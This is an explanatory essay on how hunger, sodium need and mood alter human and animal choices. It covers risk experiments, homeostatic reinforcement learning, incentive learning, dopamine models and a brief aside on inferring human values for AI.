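In a laboratory, experimenters can control who eats and when. Many have tested whether hungry people take more risks with money, because animals that are short of energy often prefer riskier sources of food. An animal that would starve on a small, certain meal has little to lose by gambling on a larger one.

For *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans* (2010), Symmonds, Emmanuel and colleagues recruited 24 healthy men and analysed data from 19. Each man chose between pairs of lotteries in three laboratory sessions a week apart, once after fasting for about 14 hours, once just after a meal of 2,066 kilocalories, and once an hour after the same meal. He made the same 200 choices each time. Each lottery showed four equally likely cards with prizes between £0 and £100, and one lottery in each pair had more widely spread prizes.

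The men chose the riskier lottery 37.4% of the time when fasting and 2.8 percentage points more often (standard error 0.9 points) just after eating. On average, a fasting man would accept £8.45 for certain in place of an even chance of £30 or nothing, but just after the meal he would want £9.40.

The men gambled slightly more when full, the opposite of the simple prediction from research on hungry animals. An hour after the meal the difference was no longer statistically significant, although the men had hardly had time to get hungry again. Symmonds and colleagues explain the pattern with hormones. Men whose ghrelin, a hormone that rises before meals, fell most after eating tended to make fewer risky choices an hour later, while those with a small fall made more. This correlation is fragile, because it accounts for 22% of the variation among only 18 people. Their theory also allowed for shifts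 in both directions at different times after a meal, so the data were unlikely to contradict it.

Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, offered people gambles for money, food and water. On average, people became more willing to take risks with money as they got hungry, contrary to what Symmonds and colleagues saw just after a meal. But the direction of the change varied between people, and the average effect can be near zero even when the effects on individuals are large. For example, if hunger made half of a group gamble ten percentage points more often and the other half ten points less often, the average would not change.

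Some of this variation could also be choice noise. Even if someone's probability of choosing each gamble stays the same, the share of gambles they choose can easily differ by seven percentage points between two sessions of about a hundred choices each. To show that hunger makes a particular person bolder or more cautious, experimenters would have to test that person several times in each state.

Hunger's effect may also depend on how people learn about the risks, which could explain the mixed results. In *Gambling on an empty stomach*, van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2023) tested 32 people, when hungry and when fed, on two tasks with money at stake. One task gave the probabilities as numbers, and in the other people had to learn the risks from experience. Hunger changed choices only in the learning task. Van Swieten and colleagues had suggested beforehand that preferences learned through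 reinforcement might be more closely tied to biological drives than those based on a description. That fits an effect of hunger on model-free control, which repeats whatever was rewarded before. But with 32 people, they could have missed a small effect on described risks, such as the 2.8 points that Symmonds and colleagues found when they showed every prize and probability.

### Fasting and sleep loss in the newest experiments

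In *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, Geysen, Brands and colleagues (2026) found no credible evidence that hunger or lack of sleep made people take more risks, though they had expected both effects. Participants chose between a certain €20 and a gamble with a stated 17% to 99% chance of winning a larger amount, up to €80.

In the hunger experiment, 37 men made 96 choices while hungry, about eight and a half hours after eating, and 96 while fed, about two and a half hours after eating. The median share of risky choices was 39% when hungry and 45% when fed. The Bayes factor was 0.31, meaning that the data were about three times as probable if hunger made no difference as if it did. In the sleep experiment, 40 other men made 48 choices after a normal night and 48 after a night without sleep. They chose the gamble 38% of the time when rested and 44% when sleep-deprived, and the data were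 only about twice as probable if sleep made no difference as if it did.

Geysen and colleagues also scanned participants' brains and found no effect of fasting or sleep loss on activity related to the value of the options. Choices seemed to become somewhat more random after the sleepless night.

These experiments are good evidence against a large effect of hunger on choices about described risks, but not against a small one. The researchers calculated after the experiments that 33 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations 80% of the time. The usual two-sided test for paired data needs about 66 people for that, and with 37 it would detect such an effect only about half the time. The participants were also all healthy young men.

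The median man in this experiment gambled less when hungry, and the men in the earlier British experiment gambled less before their meal than straight after it. Neither result is strong, but together they give little reason to expect hungry people to take more risks with money when they know the odds.

### Food, waiting and giving in the same people

Testing the same people on food and other things helps show how far hunger's effects spread. March, Ting and colleagues (2026) did this in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* with 70 people, most of them young women. Everyone fasted overnight before each of two sessions, five to ten days apart. In one session they got a protein shake with a quarter of their daily energy needs, and in the other they got nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, hunger ratings rose by an average of 22 points in the session without the shake and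 fell by an average of 36 points in the session with it.

In each session, participants made 190 choices of each of three kinds:

- A tastier food or a healthier one. The screen showed a picture of each food and its Nutri-Score, a coloured label that grades nutritional quality from A to E.
- A smaller book voucher soon or a larger one later, with delays of up to six months.
- More money for themselves or more for a charity they had picked.

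Participants received a food they had chosen and a payment based on one of the other tasks, so their choices had consequences. The researchers predicted that hunger would make people choose tastier food, wait less and give less. Before the experiment, they had registered a different hypothesis about giving, that hunger would make selfish people more selfish and generous people more generous. The data did not confirm this hypothesis.

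They report the results as coefficients on log odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing an option divided by the chance of not choosing it. To turn these into percentages, we need to know which session the coefficient describes, and the paper prints a positive coefficient for food alongside a negative test statistic. March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, had already analysed the food choices of the same 70 people. They label the coefficient as the effect of being sated, and it is negative (−0.211), so sated people chose the tasty food less often. If the later paper uses the same coding and the test statistics have the right signs, the results for a typical participant are as follows:

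| Choice | Hungry | Sated | Difference | 95% range of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tastier food | 60% | 56% | +5 points | 0 to +10 |
| Sooner, smaller voucher | 13% | 11% | +2 points | −1 to +5 |
| More money for self | 32% | 36% | −4 points | −12 to +3 |

For example, the log odds for food are 0.424 when people are hungry and $0.424 - 0.198 = 0.226$ when they are sated. These convert to probabilities of 60.4% and 55.6%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. The coefficients in the 2025 analysis give the same difference.

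March and colleagues conclude that hunger changes choices about food but not about waiting or giving. Only the difference for food is statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.049). But the coefficient for waiting is almost the same size (0.188, against 0.198 for food) and misses significance because it is estimated less precisely. The data therefore don't show that hunger affects food choices more than patience on the log-odds scale. The difference for waiting looks smaller in percentage points partly because participants nearly always waited for the larger voucher, whether or not they had eaten. For giving, the estimate is that hungry people were slightly more generous, contrary to the prediction, but the uncertainty is wide.

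March and colleagues have other evidence that hunger affects food choices differently from choices about vouchers and giving. Hungry participants spent more time looking at the food pictures, but their looking in the other two tasks didn't change detectably. The researchers also fitted an evidence-accumulation model, in which support for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold. In this model, hunger increased the weight on taste relative to health and made people neglect the Nutri-Score when they weren't looking at it. The corresponding weights for vouchers and giving stayed about the same. The one exception was that hunger weakened an initial bias towards the later voucher.

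### How much of the effect depends on looking

March and colleagues' estimates suggest that hunger led people to choose tasty food partly by making them look at it for longer. The total effect of hunger was 0.27 in log odds, or about six percentage points. Looking time accounted for 0.08 of this, or about 30%, and the other 0.19 remained after they took looking time into account. They say that attention fully mediated the effect, meaning that hunger changed choices only through looking time, because the remaining 0.19 was no longer statistically significant. But it is still more than twice as large as the part that looking time explains. The five-point difference in the table also holds looking time fixed, which is why it is smaller than the total effect.

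Even the total has a wide margin of error, from less than one point to about 13. Expectations may also account for part of it, since participants knew whether they had drunk the shake. March and Gluth mention an experiment in which people who were told that plain water would reduce their hunger wanted food less afterwards.

March and Gluth found that hunger had a markedly stronger influence on whether people chose the food they had said they wanted more, or the one with more calories, than on whether they chose the tastier one. This makes sense if hungry people are seeking energy, and it means that five points isn't a general figure for hunger's effect on food choice.

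For all three kinds of choice, the statistical models fitted better when the shift between sessions could differ from person to person. The improvement was large for vouchers and even larger for giving, where the average effect of hunger was unclear. Each person had only one session in each state, so we can't tell whether hunger made some people more selfish and others more generous, or whether something else changed over the five to ten days between sessions. Someone who had just read about a famine, for example, might have given more to her charity that day whether or not she had drunk the shake.

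### Other evidence on patience and fairness

Skrynka and Vincent, whose paper March and colleagues discuss, found that hungry people were less patient, discounting future rewards more steeply for both food and other rewards. The effect was very large for food and medium to large for the rest. March and Gluth suspected that publication bias had inflated these figures, so they planned their sample of 70 to detect a smaller effect. Across the wider literature, experimenters variously report that hungry people are less patient, more patient or no different.

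Differences between the experiments may explain part of this disagreement. Skrynka and Vincent presented all rewards in the same format, while March and colleagues used food pictures for one task and partly filled squares for the others. March and colleagues also acknowledge that book vouchers and donations may not have mattered enough to participants for hunger to have an effect, and that a protein shake may work differently from a meal with more carbohydrate.

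The most careful evidence on generosity comes from five studies by Häusser and colleagues, which March and colleagues summarise. Hunger made people slightly more selfish when they alone decided how to divide something, as in the dictator game, where one player splits money with another who has no say. It had no effect when the outcome depended on what both people did. Earlier studies that suggested a general link between hunger and selfishness therefore seem to have overstated it, at least when people have to deal with each other.

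What people eat may affect their choices, as well as whether they eat. Strang and colleagues found that people who ate a breakfast with more carbohydrate relative to protein were more likely to punish others for breaking a social norm, such as by sharing unfairly. In another experiment, people disapproved more strongly of unethical behaviour after eating bananas than after eating nothing. If these effects are real, a utility function whose only state variable is hours since the last meal would not capture them, because two people who ate at the same time could still respond differently to an unfair offer. Adding a variable for the type of meal would be enough to capture them, though, provided that its effect is the same across situations.

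### What this means for a fixed utility function

Hunger affects which foods people choose, but the size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. In Hamburg, hunger made people about five or six percentage points more likely to choose tasty food over healthy food. In Amsterdam, the difference was about 22 points (92% against 70%) when people chose a snack to eat immediately, although that gap also includes the effects of the time of day and what people had planned to eat.

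A fixed utility function does much better when hunger has a small effect on choices than when it has a large one. Suppose Ana chooses the tastier food 60.4% of the time when hungry and 55.6% when sated, and is in each state half the time. A fixed function predicts 58% in both states. She would typically have to make about 2,600 choices before her record was 20 times as probable under a function that includes hunger as under the fixed one. At three choices a day, this would take more than two years. If her rates were 92% and 70%, about 70 choices would be enough.

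Adding hunger to her utility function makes almost no difference to the forecasts in the first case but is worthwhile in the second. In both cases it takes only one state variable, which we can measure before she chooses. The snack experiment found no interaction, which is also mildly encouraging, although groups of 50 could have revealed only a fairly strong one.

Outside food choices, the main difficulty is that we can't predict whether hunger will make a given choice more or less likely. Hungry people were more willing to gamble on average in one experiment and less willing in another. Longer fasts went with more acquittals in Pakistan and India, while judges in Israel refused more parole requests as they approached a meal, for reasons that may have had little to do with food. A hunger term in Ana's utility function for money, patience or fairness would need both a direction and a size,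 and the present evidence doesn't settle either. For now, forecasts of those choices are probably at least as accurate without a hunger term as with a guessed one. This is a much weaker conclusion than the parole study seemed to support, and it gives little reason to think that missing lunch changes everything a person wants.

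## How bodily need sets the value of rewards

The last two sections treated hunger as a number added to a dish's utility, and estimated that number from choices. It can also be derived from the body's needs. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, food is rewarding because it brings the body closer to the condition it needs to be in, so the value of cake depends on how short of energy Ana is. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) derives this result by combining two older theories. One describes how the body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. The other, reinforcement learning, describes how animals and machines learn which actions bring reward, but takes the rewards as given.

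### Reward as a fall in need

The theory has three parts:

1. Each variable that the body regulates has a set point $h_i^*$, its ideal level. The current level is $h_i$.
2. The drive $D$ measures how far the body is from its set points, and grows with the distance.
3. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

If $H$ is the current state of the body and $K$ is what the outcome adds to it, then

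$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ determine the shape of the drive. With $n = 2$, $m = 1$ and only one variable, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20 units:

| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
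| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The meal is the same in every row, but it is valuable to a hungry animal, worthless to one that is nearly full, and unpleasant to one that has had enough.

This is a compact state-dependent utility function. A general $u(x,s)$ needs a separate number for every dish at every level of hunger, but this one needs only the set point, the shape of the drive and what each dish adds. We can measure the animal's level before it chooses, and the formula gives values for meals we have never offered. So in theory it passes the test for a successful repair.

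Keramati and Gutkin's formula also makes testable predictions. Earlier models multiplied meal size by the animal's need, so doubling a meal always doubled its value. Under this formula, the value of a meal at level 60 peaks at 1,600 for 40 units, falls to zero at 80 units and is negative beyond that. The formula also predicts that the animal will avoid risk. At level 60, a certain 20 units is worth 1,200, while an even chance of 40 units or nothing is worth 800 on average. When distance is squared, this gap of 400 is the same at every level of hunger, so the formula doesn't explain why animals short of energy often prefer riskier food.

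Squared distance also treats each need separately, so thirst has no effect on the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin let needs compete by choosing $n > m > 1$, which fits evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the values are unchanged when there is only one need, so the 20-unit meal at level 60 is still worth 1,200 to an animal with enough water. If the animal's water is also 40 units below its set point, the meal is worth only about 613. The function captures this interaction with just two state variables and without listing a value for every combination of hunger and thirst, which bears on the claim that an enlarged utility function needs as much detail as the mind itself.

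### Acting before the need arises

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts, meaning that later rewards count for less. Let a reward one step later count for $\gamma$ times as much, with $\gamma$ below 1, and let $D_t$ be the drive at step $t$. Each reward is a fall in drive, so the discounted total is

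$$\sum_t \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

Because the starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, an animal can increase the total only by reducing the later deviations. Without discounting, the last term vanishes and the route doesn't affect the total. Suppose one animal goes from level 60 to 80 and then to 100, while another drops from 60 to 40 before rising to 80 and then 100. Both collect 1,600 in undiscounted reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first collects 1,560 and the second 1,204.

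This explains some behaviour that present need can't. In an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Because the animal's temperature is already at its set point when the cue appears, warming up increases drive at first, but it prevents enough deviation over the following hours to be worthwhile overall.

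An animal also has to judge a meal before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the reward depends on an estimate, based on taste and smell, of what the food will do for the body. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals could peck a key for water. They learned to do so if the water was delivered by mouth, but not if it went directly into the stomach, even though it relieved their thirst equally. Saccharin is the opposite case, since it tastes as if it contains energy but supplies none.

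To explain overeating, they add a bonus $T$ to the reward from very tasty food. If $T$ is 400, our 20-unit meal breaks even at level 100 instead of 90, as though the set point had moved to 110.

The theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates. Company and novelty have no known set point, and Keramati and Gutkin call extending the theory to them a key challenge. Their evidence is also mostly simulations that reproduce known results, with $n$ and $m$ free to vary. Ana's choice between cake and salad may depend more on pleasure, health and who is eating with her than on her energy level.

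### Tasting food in the new state

The formula describes what a meal is worth when the animal eats it. But an animal usually has to choose before eating, using what it has learned about the options, and those learned values don't always adjust as its bodily needs change.

In a standard experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then feed some of the rats and let all of them press the lever again without delivering pellets, so the rats can't learn anything new about the food during the test. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, the fed rats pressed less than the hungry rats only if they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Otherwise they pressed about as much, even though the pellets were now worth less to them.

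Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call this incentive learning. On their account, an animal learns what a food is worth in a given state by eating it in that state, and until then it acts on the old value. When rats have learned a different action for each of two foods, tasting one food on a full stomach reduces only the action that produced that food. Similarly, rats that became ill after drinking a sugar solution work less for it only if they have tasted it again since the illness.

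Incentive learning has limits. After long training, rats press just as much for a food that has lost its value, even if they have tasted it since it lost that value. Model-free control would produce this behaviour, because it repeats rewarded actions without predicting their results. By contrast, rats that had learned while thirsty to work for sugar water and for salt water worked harder for the sugar water once they were hungry, apparently without first having to taste it while hungry.

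Incentive learning is a problem for $u(x,s)$ because two equally full rats can press the same lever at different rates, depending on whether they have ever eaten a pellet while full. We could defend the utility function by saying that the inexperienced rat has a false belief about how much it will enjoy the pellet, as Sam did about the wasabi, but then we need the rat's history as well as its hunger to predict what it will do. In the formula for projection bias, this rat's $\alpha$ is 1 until it tastes the pellet while full and 0 afterwards. People choosing snacks in Amsterdam fell between these extremes, perhaps because they had eaten crisps both hungry and full many times.

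### Preferring what was good when hungry

An animal's state when it learns about an option can also affect its choices long afterwards. Alex Kacelnik, Lorena Pompilio and colleagues call this effect state-dependent learned valuation. They let an animal find one source of food when hungry and another when fed, and later offer both together. Animals tend to prefer the source they found when hungry. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) note in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* that experimenters have studied such effects in starlings, locusts and fish, and that animals may keep the preference even when full. Pompilio and Kacelnik found that starlings could even prefer a source that made them wait longer for food.

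Keramati and Gutkin's formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose an animal finds source A when its level is 60 and source B when its level is 80, and each source gives 20 units. The first meal from A yields a reward of 1,200, and the first from B yields 400. An animal that stores these rewards rather than the amount of food will later choose A.

No function $u(x,s)$ can reproduce this preference if the two sources give the same food, because the outcomes then have the same utility in any state. A utility function can represent the preference if we treat "food from the source I found when hungry" as a different outcome, or if we add the animal's state at the time of learning as another variable. A researcher who raised the animal can measure that variable. For Ana, we would need to know how hungry she was when she first tried each café.

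An unnoticed difference in hunger can also make consistent animals look irrational. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) studied starlings choosing between food sources, with and without a decoy, an extra option worse than the others. Adding a decoy should not change a consistent chooser's preference between the original options, but other researchers had reported that it did in animals. Birds have to learn about each option by using it, so those trained with a decoy may eat more or less than those trained without one, and differ in hunger when tested. The decoy changed the starlings' preferences only when hunger differed between the two conditions.

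This favours state-dependent utility over the view that the birds had no stable preferences, but it doesn't explain decoy effects in people who learn about the options by reading.

### A disgusting cue that became attractive

Incentive learning and learned valuation both suggest that past experience limits how quickly a new need can change behaviour. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case where past experience did not impose this limit.

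Researchers taught 12 rats that when a certain metal lever appeared, salt water was about to arrive in their mouths through a tube. The solution was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. They learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar water, which they liked, and a third predicted nothing.

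After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats two injections that imitate severe sodium deficiency. Laboratory rats almost never experience this state, because their food contains plenty of salt. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without salt water. The rats approached it the first time they saw it that day, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although the strong solution had never tasted good to them.

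When the solution arrived later that day, the rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for pleasant tastes. Given free access to weaker salt water, they drank nearly eight times as much as usual. After several days with enough salt, they were less attracted to the lever, again without having tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

A general rise in excitability doesn't explain the result, because the rats were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to approach another lever, but this can't explain why only their response to the salt lever changed. The sample was small, but the change was large and happened in nearly every rat.

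Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use in learning and motivation, shows a similar reversal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats' dopamine neurons fell below their normal activity when the rats tasted salt, but fired in bursts when the rats were short of sodium. These bursts were larger than those the researchers had seen for sugar. Hunger can also act quickly. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that feeding rats reduced the dopamine released in response to a food cue, before the rats had experienced the cue with food again.

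The forum post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* explains why these results seem to contradict incentive learning. The salt-deprived rats acted as if they knew salt would now be satisfying, although they had never tasted it while deprived. In an incentive learning experiment, thirsty rats acted as if they knew sugar water would be especially satisfying only if they had drunk it while thirsty before.

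Robinson and Berridge propose that the two kinds of experiment test different processes. When a rat presses a lever to get food, it acts for the result and relies on its memory of how good that result was. The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue, which predicted the taste whatever the rat did. They argue that such a cue brings back the taste itself, and that the brain then works out the taste's value from the body's present state. A rat that remembered only that the lever led to something horrible would have had no reason to approach the lever.

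The distinction is not always clear. In older experiments, a lack of sodium directly increased how much rats pressed a lever that had given them salt, but a lever can be both a cue and a means of getting the reward. If people work in the same way, the smell of cake should stop tempting Ana as soon as she is full, while her decision to cross town for cake might depend on whether she has ever eaten it after a large lunch.

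### Three models of changing needs

Berridge and his colleagues call the pull of a cue its incentive salience. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to psychologists including Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a cue for food motivates an animal strongly when it is hungry and much less when it is full. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* turns this into a formula. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt, the pull of a cue is

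$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the value the animal has learned, $\kappa$ depends on its present state, and the last term covers rewards further ahead. Suppose nothing further ahead matters and the salt lever has a learned value of −1. In the state in which the rat was trained, $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the lever repels the rat. If a lack of sodium raises $\kappa$ to 10, the lever's value jumps to about +1.3 without any new learning.

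However, the same $\kappa$ would also give the lever that predicted nothing a value of 2.3 instead of 0, and the rats ignored that lever. So $\kappa$ has to apply only to cues for salt, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain identifies those cues. Keramati and Gutkin add that incentive salience can't explain why animals raise their body temperature before an injection of alcohol, because the animals don't need warmth when they see the cue.

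van Swieten and Bogacz instead build need into learning. They define motivation $m$ as the desired level minus the current level, and approximate the utility of an outcome as $mr$, where $r$ is the amount received. This makes food worthless at the set point and unpleasant above it, though unlike Keramati and Gutkin's formula it takes no account of a large meal that overshoots. The animal learns an estimate $V$ of the amount. Its prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and the resulting change in $V$ are

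$$\delta = mr - mV, \qquad \Delta V \propto m\delta = m^2(r - V)$$

They tested the model on dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues, who had varied whether rats had enough sodium or were short of it during training and during testing. In standard learning theory, dopamine responds to an unexpected reward and then, as the animal learns, to the cue that predicts it. Cone and colleagues saw this shift to the cue only in rats that were short of sodium during both training and testing. In rats trained with enough sodium but tested when short of it, dopamine responded to the salt and not to the cue, as if the rats had learned nothing. In rats tested with enough sodium, dopamine responded to neither, whatever their sodium level during training.

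The model reproduces these results with $m$ at 2 for deprived rats and 0.2 for the others. With these values, a deprived rat's estimate changes 100 times as fast at the start of training, so the other rats barely learn what the cue predicts. The model could also explain why animals prefer food sources they found when hungry, since they would have learned more about those sources. If so, the preference should fade with long training, as the estimates for both sources approach the true amount.

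The model may be able to explain why the rats responded to the salt lever even though they had enough sodium during training. Because $m$ is squared in the learning rule, a rat well above its set point learns as fast as one equally far below. If such strong salt water made $m$ clearly negative during training, the rats would learn how much salt the lever predicted and therefore dislike the lever. They would like it as soon as $m$ became positive. However, this explanation requires $m$ to have been very different in the two experiments.

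Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and weights these values by current need:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is a situation, such as seeing a lever, $V_i(x)$ is how much reward of type $i$ that situation predicts, and $m_i$ is the current weight on that type. If the salt lever has a value of 1 for salt and 0 for everything else, the rat avoids it when the weight on salt is −1 and approaches it when a lack of sodium raises the weight to 2. The sugar lever has no salt value, so it stays as attractive as before, and the third lever has no value of any type. While the weights stay constant, the model makes the same predictions as ordinary reinforcement learning.

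An animal could also adjust to a new need by planning ahead, but Millidge and colleagues point out that planning takes much more computation and probably depends on the cortex. Fruit flies adapt their behaviour to their needs without a cortex. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some types of reward than to others. In recordings from one monkey, Millidge and colleagues found that some neurons responded more to pictures that predicted banana and others to pictures that predicted juice. They call the test preliminary because it included only 19 neurons.

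Reward bases are about as close as a model of learning comes to $u(x,s)$. The weights are the state variables, one for each need, and each learned value applies in every state. Because of this, the basic model doesn't explain the results that were a problem for $u(x,s)$. Contrary to those results, it predicts that a rat that learned to press for pellets when hungry will press less as soon as it is full, without having to taste them again, and that two equally good sources of food will end up with the same value however hungry the animal was when it found them. Ana's brain may well use something like reward bases when she smells food and older, stored values when she follows a routine. A model that covers both would have to specify which process is in control.

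### Hunger and habit in people

Stored values matter more if hunger makes people rely on them. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* (van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar, 2021) tested this with 32 people, each seen once after 14 hours without food and once after a full breakfast.

Participants played a game of 201 rounds. In each round, they chose one of two rockets, which flew to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, they chose one of two aliens, which might give them a point worth a penny. The chance of a point changed slowly during the game, so they had to keep learning.

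A player's next choice after an unusual flight shows how she is choosing. Suppose Ana takes the red rocket, it flies to the planet that the blue one usually visits, and she wins a point there. Under model-free control, she takes the red rocket again because she won a point after taking it. Under model-based control, which means choosing by predicting the results of actions, she switches to the blue rocket because it is more likely to take her back to that planet.

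People used both strategies. Hunger strengthened the model-free one (p = 0.019) and had no detectable effect on the model-based one (p = 0.799). On average, winning a point raised the chance of choosing the same rocket again by about five percentage points more when people were hungry than when they were fed. In a fitted model of their learning, hungry people also adjusted the values of the rockets faster after each result. They won about seven more points when hungry, so hunger did not make them worse at the game.

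The evidence that hunger affects only one of the two systems is weaker. The 95% range for the change was 0.02 to 0.19 in the model-free index and −0.08 to 0.10 in the model-based index. These ranges overlap, and the difference between the two changes could easily be due to chance. Van Swieten and colleagues also can't rule out that hungry people paid less attention to the instructions, which would make them look more model-free.

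If the result holds up, hunger can also affect choice by changing how strongly people learn from their winnings. The reward was money, which doesn't relieve hunger, so $u(x,s)$ gives no obvious reason for hunger to matter. A person who was hungry this morning may therefore choose differently after lunch because of what she learned while hungry.

### Is one of the systems the real utility function?

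Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, draws on a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan to suggest that if several systems in the brain value the same options differently, only one may represent what a person wants. If someone poisons the cheese that a lever delivers, the model-free system still values pressing the lever, while the model-based system does not. The proposal also includes a Pavlovian system, which automatically approaches pleasant things and avoids unpleasant ones. For example, animals keep running towards food even when an experimenter has arranged for it to move away as they approach.

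Muehlhauser suggests that people violate the axioms of expected utility because all three systems influence their choices. He thinks that on reflection he might accept the model-based system's preferences as his own values and reject the other two systems as crude shortcuts. He wanted to know whether this could help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If people rejected those two systems, the AI could ignore much of the inconsistency in their behaviour. He admits that nobody yet knows whether the model-based system has a coherent utility function.

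Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he was suspicious of the idea because it would make the problem much easier. He expected someone to then announce, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Suppose Ana's affection for an old friend is largely the warmth she feels as soon as he walks in, built up over hundreds of enjoyable lunches. A system that kept only her plans might treat the friend as a means to good conversation and replace him when someone wittier came along. On reflection, Ana would probably not agree that her affection was an error.

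The experiments on rats also support Yudkowsky's suspicion, because they show that the system that plans best isn't always the one with the most accurate values. The proposal assumes that the model-based system is the one that keeps up with what outcomes are now worth. But rats that pressed a lever for food, which seem to have acted partly by foreseeing the result, used an out-of-date value until they had tasted the food again. The rats that adjusted immediately to a new need were responding to a Pavlovian cue.

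In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the model-based (planning) system gets at least some of its ultimate goals from the body, because food is worth planning for only if it reduces a need. If that is right, we can't find out what a person wants by considering only their planning system, since their plans get much of their value from outside that system.

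## How mood and small events change choices

Hunger makes food more valuable because food relieves it. Mood can also change choices unrelated to its cause. Good news at work might lift Ana's mood and lead her to buy a lottery ticket on her way to lunch, even though the news changes neither the prize nor her chance of winning. A utility function can include mood as an internal state, but only if we can say what changes mood and how mood affects the value of an option.

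### Mood as an average of recent surprises

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood tracks whether things have recently gone better or worse than expected. The formula comes from Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*. When a person who expects $v$ receives a reward $r$, their model takes four steps:

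1. Mood $m$ biases how large the reward seems. The perceived reward is $\tilde r = r f^{m}$, where $f$ sets the strength of the bias.
2. The prediction error is the perceived reward minus the expected one, $\delta = \tilde r - v$.
3. The expectation moves part of the way towards the perceived reward: $v \leftarrow v + \eta_v \delta$.
4. A running average of prediction errors also moves, $h \leftarrow h + \eta_h(\delta - h)$, and the new mood is $m = \tanh(h)$.

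The tanh function, which *Navigating Uncertainty* gives for the last step, just keeps mood between −1 and 1.

Suppose Ana starts in a neutral mood, her update rate $\eta_h$ is 0.2, and she has five surprises of size 1. The running average rises to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and finally 0.67, which gives a mood of 0.59. If $f$ is 1.2, a reward of 10 now seems like 11.1. In an equally bad mood it would seem like 9.0. Five outcomes that match her expectations would then bring the average down from 0.67 to 0.22. If $f$ were 1, her mood would still change but wouldn't affect how she saw rewards.

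This bias can be useful when rewards rise and fall together. An animal might expect 10 fruits from every tree when warm weather raises the yield of each to 12. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no effect of mood, one visit to a tree raises its estimate for that tree to 10.2. If good surprises at other trees have already raised its mood to 0.59, the 12 fruits seem like 13.4 and the estimate rises to 10.34. The animal adjusts faster without working out that the weather is the cause. The bias also helps when one increase predicts another, as in early spring.

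But the bias can also cause repeated mood swings. If a good mood makes a reward of 10 seem like 11, Ana comes to expect 11. When her mood fades, the same 10 disappoints her, which makes the next 10 seem smaller, and she learns to expect too little. Pleasant surprises then start the cycle again. Eldar and Niv simulated a person who receives exactly 10 every time. With no bias, mood and expectations settled down, but at $f = 1.2$ they kept swinging up and down. Eldar and Niv suggest that something similar may happen in bipolar disorder.

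The equations imply that, near equilibrium, the swings persist once $r \ln f$ exceeds roughly $1 + \eta_v/\eta_h$. If the update rates are equal, the threshold for $f$ is about 1.2 when the reward is 10, but more than 7 when the reward is 1. So we can infer little about stability from $f$ unless we know how large the rewards are.

Learning too slowly from bad news can also keep mood low. Suppose rewards of 0 and 10 are equally likely, and Ana's learning rate is 0.2 after good surprises but 0.1 after bad ones. If we ignore any effect of mood on perception, her expectation settles around 6.7, although the average reward is 5. She is therefore disappointed by about 1.7 on average, however long she keeps learning.

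### What moves happiness

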